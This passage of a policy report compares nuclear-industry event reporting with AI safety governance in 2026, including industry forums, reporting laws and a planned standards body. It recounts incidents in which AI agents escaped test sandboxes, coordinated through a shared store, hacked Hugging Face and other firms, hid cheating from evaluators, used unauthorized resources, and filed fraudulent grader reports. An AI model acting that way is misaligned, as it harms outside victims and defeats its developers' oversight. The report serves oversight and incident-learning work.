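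Little has been published about what the companies have shared. Before the agreement, the Forum arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about several jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reported that members had since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that a researcher or an attacker might ask.

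The Forum credits this exchange with concrete improvements at several companies, but it has not described the improvements or said how many reports members have shared. The equivalent nuclear figures are public, and INPO has described individual cases in enough detail for outsiders to learn from them. The Forum may have good reasons for secrecy, since a published jailbreak can help attackers. It could still publish the number of reports, how quickly members sent them and how many led to a change. Without such figures, outsiders cannot tell how much members use the exchange.

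The press has reported one specific use of the Forum. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described how the three companies were using it to detect "adversarial distillation", in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model on them. They were particularly concerned about Chinese competitors. The case shows that fierce rivals can exchange information about a current problem, but outsiders had caused this one, and all three companies stood to lose money from it. Deciding to share information was much easier for them than for a company that has to tell its rivals about its own failure.

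In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum took a step towards a common severity scale. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a method for comparing jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Assessors score how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it enables, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the framework to CVSS, the scale security specialists use to rate software flaws.

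The Forum's framework grades jailbreaks, much as INPO's staff judge the significance of event reports. It does not grade the company whose safeguards failed. Without a common scale, two developers could rate the same jailbreak differently and spend their time on the less dangerous of two problems. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors reach similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

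### Sharing, reporting and response

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes between "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response", terms that people often use interchangeably. It does so because it thinks a system designed for one may do the others badly.

The Forum uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange in which companies, researchers and governments can all share what they have learned, and learn from one another, in time to prevent harm. The Forum thinks this depends on trust, and that companies will stop contributing if they fear a penalty, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage.

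In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a public authority after an event that meets a set definition. Information flows in one direction, and the company is usually legally required to send it. The Forum wants precise definitions, written with help from the companies that must report. It warns that a broad definition would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones, while a vague one would lead companies to report different things. It also wants deadlines that leave time for analysis, since a company that must explain an incident within days may explain it wrongly.

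Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it. The developer's own technical, legal and security staff lead it, with help from outside specialists or government agencies if necessary. A legal duty to report incidents does not make a company able to respond to them, so the Forum recommends that companies prepare teams and rehearse procedures.

The Forum sensibly distinguishes incident reporting, which is mandatory and goes to government, from information sharing, which is voluntary and takes place among companies. INPO's event reports combine features of both. Nuclear operators must file them, but they go to INPO, and other members can read them. The Forum's scheme has no category for information that companies have a duty to share with one another.

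The difference matters most for near misses, events that did no serious harm but could have. The Forum thinks that many will fall below the threshold for a formal report and that voluntary channels suit them better. INPO learns a great deal from such cases, including the damaged diesel generator, which the station had to report. An AI developer could keep an equally instructive near miss to itself without breaking any Forum rule.

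The Forum's argument for keeping the two channels apart is that companies would share less if telling a rival about a problem automatically created a duty to tell the government. Nuclear operators have both duties, but they have had decades to get used to them, and their event reports to INPO stay confidential. The Forum also represents the companies that would have to obey any reporting law, so its preference for narrow definitions is partly self-interested.

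### What the scores of 16 companies show

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains the best available comparison of members with other companies. It covers 16 companies that made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, on matters such as testing models, sharing information and protecting models from theft. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

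The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent.

The study does not show that membership made these companies more responsible. The Forum requires applicants to have published safety guidelines and to support outside testing, so companies that would score well were more likely to get in. Two of the indicators cover a forum or other mechanism for sharing information, so belonging to the Forum may have earned points directly. The members are also large developers of general-purpose models, the kind of company the White House wrote the commitments for, and Wang and colleagues considered some of the commitments a poor fit for other kinds.

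Early signatories also scored higher, but six of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 are now the Forum's members. Because the two groups overlap so much, the scores cannot separate the effect of joining the Forum from the effect of whatever led those companies to sign early.

Wang and colleagues collected evidence up to the end of 2024, when Amazon and Meta had belonged to the Forum for about seven months. The members signed their information-sharing agreement in March 2025, so the study contains no evidence about the part of the Forum's work that most resembles INPO's.

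The scores also depend on what companies chose to publish. Companies averaged only 17 percent for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero. Some may have had weak security, while others may have had good security that they did not want to describe to potential thieves. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose what they have done in a form that others can verify. Confidential inspection is another way to find out how good a company's security is, since an inspector could examine it without publishing the details.

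### Testing by a rival and by an outsider

Nobody inspects frontier developers as INPO inspects nuclear plants, but two exercises have come close in different ways. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and each published its results that August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic ran its own safety tests on four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI ran its tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies relaxed some safeguards around their models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

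Each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused less often but made more errors. A developer can learn from such an exercise because a rival's tests may catch problems that its own tests miss.

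In this exercise, the companies tested models that were already on sale, but they did not watch each other's staff at work, as INPO's evaluation teams do. The equivalent in AI would be for an Anthropic engineer to sit with OpenAI's safety team and see whether it investigated warnings and whether managers overruled it before a release.

METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has examined a developer more closely. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. In a separate review that month, METR judged that Anthropic's August risk report had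 understated the acceleration.

METR, an outsider, examined the company's account of itself and found a fault in it, as INPO's teams do when they return to a plant. The conclusion was public, whereas INPO would have kept it private. But METR examined only one question at one company, with that company's permission, and companies had not agreed, as members of a common body, to face the same examination or act on the result.

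Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published assessment, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up. An evaluation team that included employees of OpenAI or Google would have seen it before anyone could remove it. A maintenance supervisor visiting another utility's nuclear plant rarely learns anything so valuable to a competitor. Frontier developers may therefore find it easier to give access to independent evaluators than to peers, even though peers would often better understand what they saw.

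### A joint disclosure about cryptography

Rival developers have also coordinated what they tell the public. On 5 December 2026, two of them issued the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before telling the public. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods.

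The government had time to act before the joint statement appeared. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer cryptographic standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) linked this warning to the two companies' disclosures. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer standards. Both brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

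Computer security specialists call this approach coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before anyone else, and withholds details that would help an attacker. The two companies managed this even though they compete for the same customers. Their work is a promising example of cooperation over a dangerous capability, one of the subjects the Forum's agreement covers.

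It is weaker evidence that developers would report their own failures, because the flaws were in cryptography that other people had designed. Neither company had to admit a mistake, and the one whose models found the flaws also gained publicity for what those models could do.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The second industry body would deal with some of these gaps. On 15 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, an idea that grew out of Demis Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards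 Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, as Hassabis had proposed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards before the government became more involved.

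According to 李, SAFA would have four main functions: supporting outside testing of models before release, writing standards for reporting safety and security incidents, specifying how developers should carry out their existing voluntary commitments, and certifying independent auditors. The incident standards could give developers a common rule about what to report, which they now lack. Specifying how to carry out the commitments would address Wang and colleagues' complaint that companies had made vague promises that nobody could check.

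The working group has discussed, but not decided, whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members doubt it has the resources to test increasingly complex models. The group has not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. SAFA's enforcement powers are also unknown, a major gap in a plan modelled on FINRA.

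The working group was considering several well-known people to lead SAFA, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Leaders with a reputation outside the industry might give SAFA some independence from the companies that pay for it, although INPO's authority has come mainly from the chief executives on its board.

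Membership is the most contentious question. SAFA would set the thresholds for which models need evaluation, and the working group has not settled the rules for joining. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to join the first round of evaluations, but the standards could cover them later if their models become capable enough. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had advised President Trump against the idea.

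Smaller companies fear that the founders would write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. According to 李, a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another organisation, whether or not it solves the problem.

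By 6 December 2026, the three companies had not publicly announced SAFA's launch, leaders or rules. Meanwhile, the government had begun to ask for some of the same things. In October, the White House's new AI task force told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that in early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

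This accord is not binding. According to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report drawing on Semafor, the companies also promised to set standards for their internal controls by the end of January 2027 and to create independent committees to review whether the companies were keeping to the accord. But they had not fully defined which "key areas" the controls should monitor.

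The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the earlier plan for a regulator. If the companies meet the deadline, they will probably have hired their first auditors before SAFA is ready to certify any.

### INPO, the Forum and SAFA side by side

The entries for SAFA describe the plan reported in September 2026, which may change before any launch.

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum | SAFA (planned) |
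|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every operator of a US commercial nuclear plant; 22 members. | Six US companies. Applicants must show a record of safety work. | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it. Rules for joining undecided; Meta and many open-model developers expected to be outside at first. |
| Event reports | Compulsory, with deadlines. Other members can read them. | Voluntary sharing of vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. | Would set standards for reporting incidents. No public detail on who would see the reports. |
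| Follow-up checks | Visiting teams check whether a plant's response to the main recommendations has worked. | None announced. | None announced, though certified auditors could carry them out. |
| Peer evaluation | About every two years, by teams that include staff of other operators. | None. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 under their own arrangement. | None announced. The plan relies on outside testers and auditors. |
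| Ratings | Each plant gets a confidential rating from 1 to 5. | Rates cyber jailbreaks but not companies. | None announced. |
| Sanctions | Pressure from chief executives, higher insurance costs and, as a last resort, suspension. | None announced. | Powers not yet specified. |
| Regulator | The NRC licenses the plants and can fine operators or revoke a licence. | No US licensing regulator for frontier AI. | Planned without government oversight. Three bills in Congress would create a regulator; none has passed. |

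## What counts as an event, and how one was shared in 2026

INPO's exchange of reports starts with rules on what a plant's staff should report. AI developers have no common rules of this kind, and the laws that now require them to report incidents mainly cover harm that has already happened. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI largely decided for itself what other developers would learn from the case, and when.

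### Definitions in nuclear law and AI law

Federal rules list the events that a nuclear plant must report to the NRC, and most of them concern the condition of the plant. An operator has four hours to report the start of any shutdown "required by the plant's Technical Specifications", which set the limits within which the plant may run. It has eight hours to report that the plant's main safety barriers are "seriously degraded". The same deadline applies to any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of the systems that shut down or cool the reactor. A written report is generally due within 60 days. An event can be reportable even if nobody is hurt and no radiation escapes. Words like "seriously" call for judgement, so the NRC publishes a guide with worked examples.

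California's SB 53, passed in 2025, was the state's first law on the safety of frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

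The law counts four kinds of incident. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, if either causes "death or bodily injury". The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

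A near miss can therefore qualify only under the fourth heading, and the developer has to judge whether it materially increased the risk. A nuclear plant must report that a safety system could have failed when needed, but a developer in California whose test environment has leaked for a month has no similar duty if nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. Ziosi and colleagues think California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how officials should sort what they receive.

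New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's categories but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticise New York for deciding which models the law covers by the money and computing power spent on training them. They think an agent's danger depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where people use it. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and that developers of open models often cannot see incidents on other people's computers.

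The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, to include serious harm to health, property or the environment, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) summarises what signatories must send: a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, details another developer could use.

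However, other developers do not receive these reports. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the reports go to the authorities and that the code's duties do not cover misalignment without measurable harm. Misalignment here means behaviour that a model's developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. The AI Act also exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, so it is unclear whether the Act applies to internal prototypes.

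Researchers have proposed wider definitions. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both events that caused harm and near misses, but acknowledges that there was no consensus on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025. Matias and Zhang wrote in October 2026 that there were still no standards for AI incidents. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups frontier AI with civil nuclear power and aviation as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. But its proposed duty applies after deployment, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

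### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it to look for the answers to a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet.

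The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note in an internal software store asking for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used the store to get onto the internet, which was forbidden. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

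On 27 June, a security alarm led staff to agents running ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, removed the weaknesses they had found, and told the vendor about the flaw in its software. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response still had not understood the significance of the message board.

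On 8 July, agents got out again by a different route. Between 11 and 13 July, they entered parts of Hugging Face's live systems, using login credentials left exposed online and previously unknown flaws. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions, and that the agents reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any software it distributed.

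Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system without identifying the system's owner. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure was published, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

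A new alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI stopped the test and published its first account on 21 July, writing that its own security team had discovered the activity (OpenAI, 2026). However, the later technical report shows that the alarm came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and six days after the break-in had ended.

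Other developers had to wait for the details. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report "for everyone" once its review was complete. Five days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the victim's thorough account with OpenAI's short update. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees traced the breach to May in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. The eventual technical report was unusually frank about missed warnings and contained a lot that other companies could use.

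### What other developers found

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes these cases and mentions a more recent one at Meta. It favours licensed outside verifiers and points out that the public knows about the incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them.

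Anthropic's search shows what an event report is for. Anthropic checked its logs much as a nuclear plant inspects its own generator after reading about a damaged one elsewhere. But if Anthropic had noticed the break-ins when they happened and warned its competitors, OpenAI might have examined its own test environments more closely before July.

In another OpenAI case, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported in early September that they had found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

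OpenAI had classed the wiki posts as misalignment, similar to examples it had already published, but had treated the Hugging Face episode as a security incident. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. In both episodes, agents used the internet in ways OpenAI had not intended, so a definition based on what the agents did would have covered both, whichever team at OpenAI handled them.

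### Why the law required so little

California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is unsurprising given the text of the law, since the agents injured nobody and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion.

The clause on deception comes closest to applying. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own records to hide cheating from the evaluator, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. But to count as a critical safety incident, the deception would also have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it did, and the law has no separate provision for a model that has only escaped.

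OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara. But the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry, so other developers still depended on what OpenAI chose to publish.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) justified them by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

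### The same case under INPO's procedure

The table follows the Hugging Face case through the steps that INPO and its members take after an event. Redwood Research, which appears in the table alongside METR, also studies AI safety.

| INPO's step | What happened in the Hugging Face case | Was there an AI counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| A plant reports a near miss. | OpenAI had published some early signs that agents were misusing the internet. No common rule required it to report the warnings of May to early July to other developers. | Partly, by choice |
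| A plant files a preliminary record of an urgent event within six business days. | OpenAI published an account one day after linking its agents to the breach. | Yes, by choice |
| INPO's staff screen the report and judge its significance. | No central body did this for the industry. | No |
| Other members read the report in a shared database. | Developers read public posts and a technical report, or heard the talk at Black Hat. They may also have exchanged information confidentially through the Frontier Model Forum. | Partly, by choice |
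| INPO issues recommendations that members must follow. | OpenAI published a plan for itself. Anthropic decided on its own to search its records. | No |
| A visiting team checks the response. | METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour for OpenAI. No common body sent a team to check the repairs, at OpenAI or at other developers. | No |
| Chief executives and the insurer put pressure on a plant that responds badly. | Developers have no common body or mutual insurer that could do this. | No |

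OpenAI published its first account sooner than INPO's deadline for urgent events would have required, but the lost chance to warn earlier mattered more. If OpenAI had been an INPO member and had counted six business days from 5 July, when responders discovered the takeover of the software store, its report would have been due on 13 July, the last day of the breach. If it had counted from 26 May, the report would have been due in early June, more than five weeks before agents entered Hugging Face.

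Staff were least likely to recognise the May activity as an event, because they had seen only some odd notes and a leak in a research environment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, already included a written procedure for identifying critical safety incidents and reporting them externally. The technical report acknowledges that unusual behaviour by agents does not always fit the familiar categories of safety or security incident. A definition of an event would therefore have helped OpenAI's own staff, even if no other company had read the report.

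### OpenAI's own disclosure process

On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary process for disclosing misalignment and published six new cases. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and decide whether it is ready to publish or needs a minor or larger investigation.

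OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, which usually involve other companies, take longer, although OpenAI may issue an early notice. Legal or security obligations can also delay the details. An employee who thinks a case should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

The six-day target happens to match INPO's deadline for the most urgent events. The process favours disclosure even when an incident's importance is uncertain, so it covers more than any of the laws described above. The process also makes the results public, so companies outside any industry group can read them, including small and foreign developers. But OpenAI decides what qualifies and how long the investigation takes, and it can change the process at any time. It told Axios that it wants to develop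 more objective criteria with other developers, standards bodies and regulators.

By 16 October, the disclosure page listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. The four newest additions all happened in June, and OpenAI was unaware of three of them until August or September. In one, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, an agent paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

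A publication deadline does not help with a case nobody has noticed. An unplanned shutdown at a nuclear plant is hard to miss, but an AI agent's misconduct may be buried among millions of records of ordinary work. OpenAI found much of it only by searching old records with better tools. One case on the page suggests that disclosure can be quick once staff know what to look for. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports, and OpenAI added the case to the page within ten days.

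### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief recommends seven changes to the reporting laws, and the Hugging Face case illustrates the need for most of them:

1. **Include near misses.** This could have covered the warnings of May, June and early July.
2. **Include training, evaluation and internal use.** All of OpenAI's activity took place in these settings.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** OpenAI brought in outside experts voluntarily, but GovAI thinks the limited scope of such investigations left important questions unanswered.
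4. **Make it easier to trace an agent to its operator.** Hugging Face had to announce the attack without knowing where it came from.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** Anthropic could find its old incidents only because it still had the records.
6. **Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.** With that protection, a developer would have less reason to wait for complete certainty.
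7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.** This would supply the last stages of INPO's procedure, which had no counterpart in July.

The first two would have the greatest immediate effect, because a law cannot trigger an investigation of an event it does not cover. They would also greatly increase the number of reports, so the Frontier Model Forum's objection that broad definitions cause serious cases to get lost among trivial ones deserves an answer. INPO addressed this problem by having its own staff sort the reports, but none of the AI laws gives other developers such a service.

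The safe harbour would be harder to design. INPO keeps its members' reports confidential, while OpenAI has chosen to publish. A law could combine the two by keeping the first report private and publishing the lessons after the developer has fixed the flaw. SB 53 already shields incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state must also publish an anonymised annual summary, but that would come too late for a developer that needs to check its test environment this week.

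### Whether the lessons outlast the models

Nuclear operators can use a report for decades because their plants last that long, but AI models do not. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype behind the Hugging Face breach on 25 July, twelve days after the breach ended. By mid-October, GPT-6 Astra had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, as the company's flagship. A report that mainly described one model's quirks could be obsolete before INPO's 90-day deadline for a complete record of a less urgent event.

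Some of the lessons from July were of this kind. OpenAI found that certain forms of cheating had increased during the training runs that produced the prototype. The exact rate matters little to a company with a different model, but the same problems can recur across models. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found notes instructing the model to hide mistakes or invent missing data in its later work. According to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*, these notes appeared in about 2 percent of the model's internal summaries and in a much smaller share of GPT-6 Astra's. The lesson was less urgent for the later model but still applied.

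Most of OpenAI's repairs had little to do with any particular model. They fall into four areas:

- **Test environments.** Separate agents shared one software store, which gave them a place to leave messages and a way out to the internet. OpenAI has since put high-risk work in stronger sandboxes, with two independent layers of network protection.
- **Permissions.** Many tasks used the same shared credential for the store. OpenAI removed it from new research work and has restricted which outside addresses agents can reach.
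- **Monitoring.** OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding and paid less attention to research. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.
- **Staff practice.** In June the on-call staff let a suspicious test continue. Now, if the teams who receive a severe alert cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

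A competitor could check each of these points without knowing anything about how OpenAI trained its models. The last point resembles the lessons for managers that INPO drew from Davis-Besse.

The disclosed cases support the same view. Fried and Sabin describe six individually, and Forlini's October article describes four more. By a rough count, seven of these ten depended on something an agent could reach, such as an exposed password, a public file-hosting service, another agent's workspace or an internal system. The other three mainly concerned dishonesty by the model: the notes about hiding mistakes, instructions a model wrote to itself to ignore its developers, and the grader's fraudulent reports. Anthropic's three break-ins belong with the larger group because they began with a contractor's mistake about a network connection.

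OpenAI chose the cases in this count and has cautioned that they do not measure how often misalignment occurs. An agent that reaches an outside website may be easier to find than one that quietly falsifies its work. The two kinds of cause also overlap, because an exposed password does no harm until an agent uses it. But some experimental evidence supports looking at the surroundings. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that accompany ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack the infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons.

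A lesson about test environments can still go out of date if it is too specific. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found in its software store. Testing resumed on the 7th, and on the 8th agents got out again through a previously unknown flaw. A report that only told other developers to fix the earlier weaknesses would have been little use two days later. More general advice lasts longer, such as putting several independent barriers around an agent, assuming that one will fail, and stopping the test when an alarm goes off.

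That advice was not new in 2026. Fried and Sabin reported that many security experts thought basic precautions would have prevented many of these incidents. OpenAI's Kai Chen accepted that inadequate controls were part of the cause, along with models that had improved faster than the company expected. Developers might therefore benefit more from having someone check whether they follow known precautions than from hearing new lessons. INPO does this for nuclear operators, sending people to check that they maintain their generators even though they already know they should.

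Developers replace models quickly, which makes those checks more urgent. A nuclear plant that improves its maintenance can expect to run much the same equipment next year, but a developer that builds a secure sandbox for today's model may soon put a more capable one inside it. An inspection every two years would miss several generations of models. INPO's searchable archive would suit AI better than its inspection schedule, because developers could keep the general lessons for years but would have to retest their safeguards with each major model.

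## Whether one company's accident harms the others

Frontier developers would have a selfish reason to inspect one another if an accident at one of them badly hurt the rest. After the Three Mile Island accident, other nuclear operators faced stricter rules, a hostile public and falling share prices. If the damage had been much greater, federal law would also have made them help compensate the victims. The AI incidents of 2026 did little direct damage, so they are an imperfect test of whether AI developers are exposed in the same ways.

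### New rules for everyone

The Three Mile Island accident released little radiation and had no detectable health effects, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The NRC nevertheless tightened its oversight, and utilities across the industry, including those with clean records, had to change how they trained operators, planned for emergencies and protected people from radiation. *Panic at Three Mile Island*, an article on the Engineering and Technology History Wiki, attributes huge increases in operating costs and many cancelled plants to the extra oversight.

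Something similar has begun in Australia. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a government data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the service concerned until 10 September, by email, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at first directed his anger at OpenAI, saying it had taken too long to reveal the breach (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026). In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic appeared before the same committee, which questioned it about training data and copyright.

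By 10 November, the government was planning rules for the whole industry. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a proposed AI safety regulator that could penalise any AI company for breaching mandatory safety duties, refusing independent checks of its models or failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply if a company's model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Albanese said the breach's direct implications were minor, but worried that a similar failure elsewhere could be more serious.

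Australia was already moving towards stricter regulation, and the breach sped this up, according to The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026). If the plans become law, Google and Anthropic will have to obey them too.

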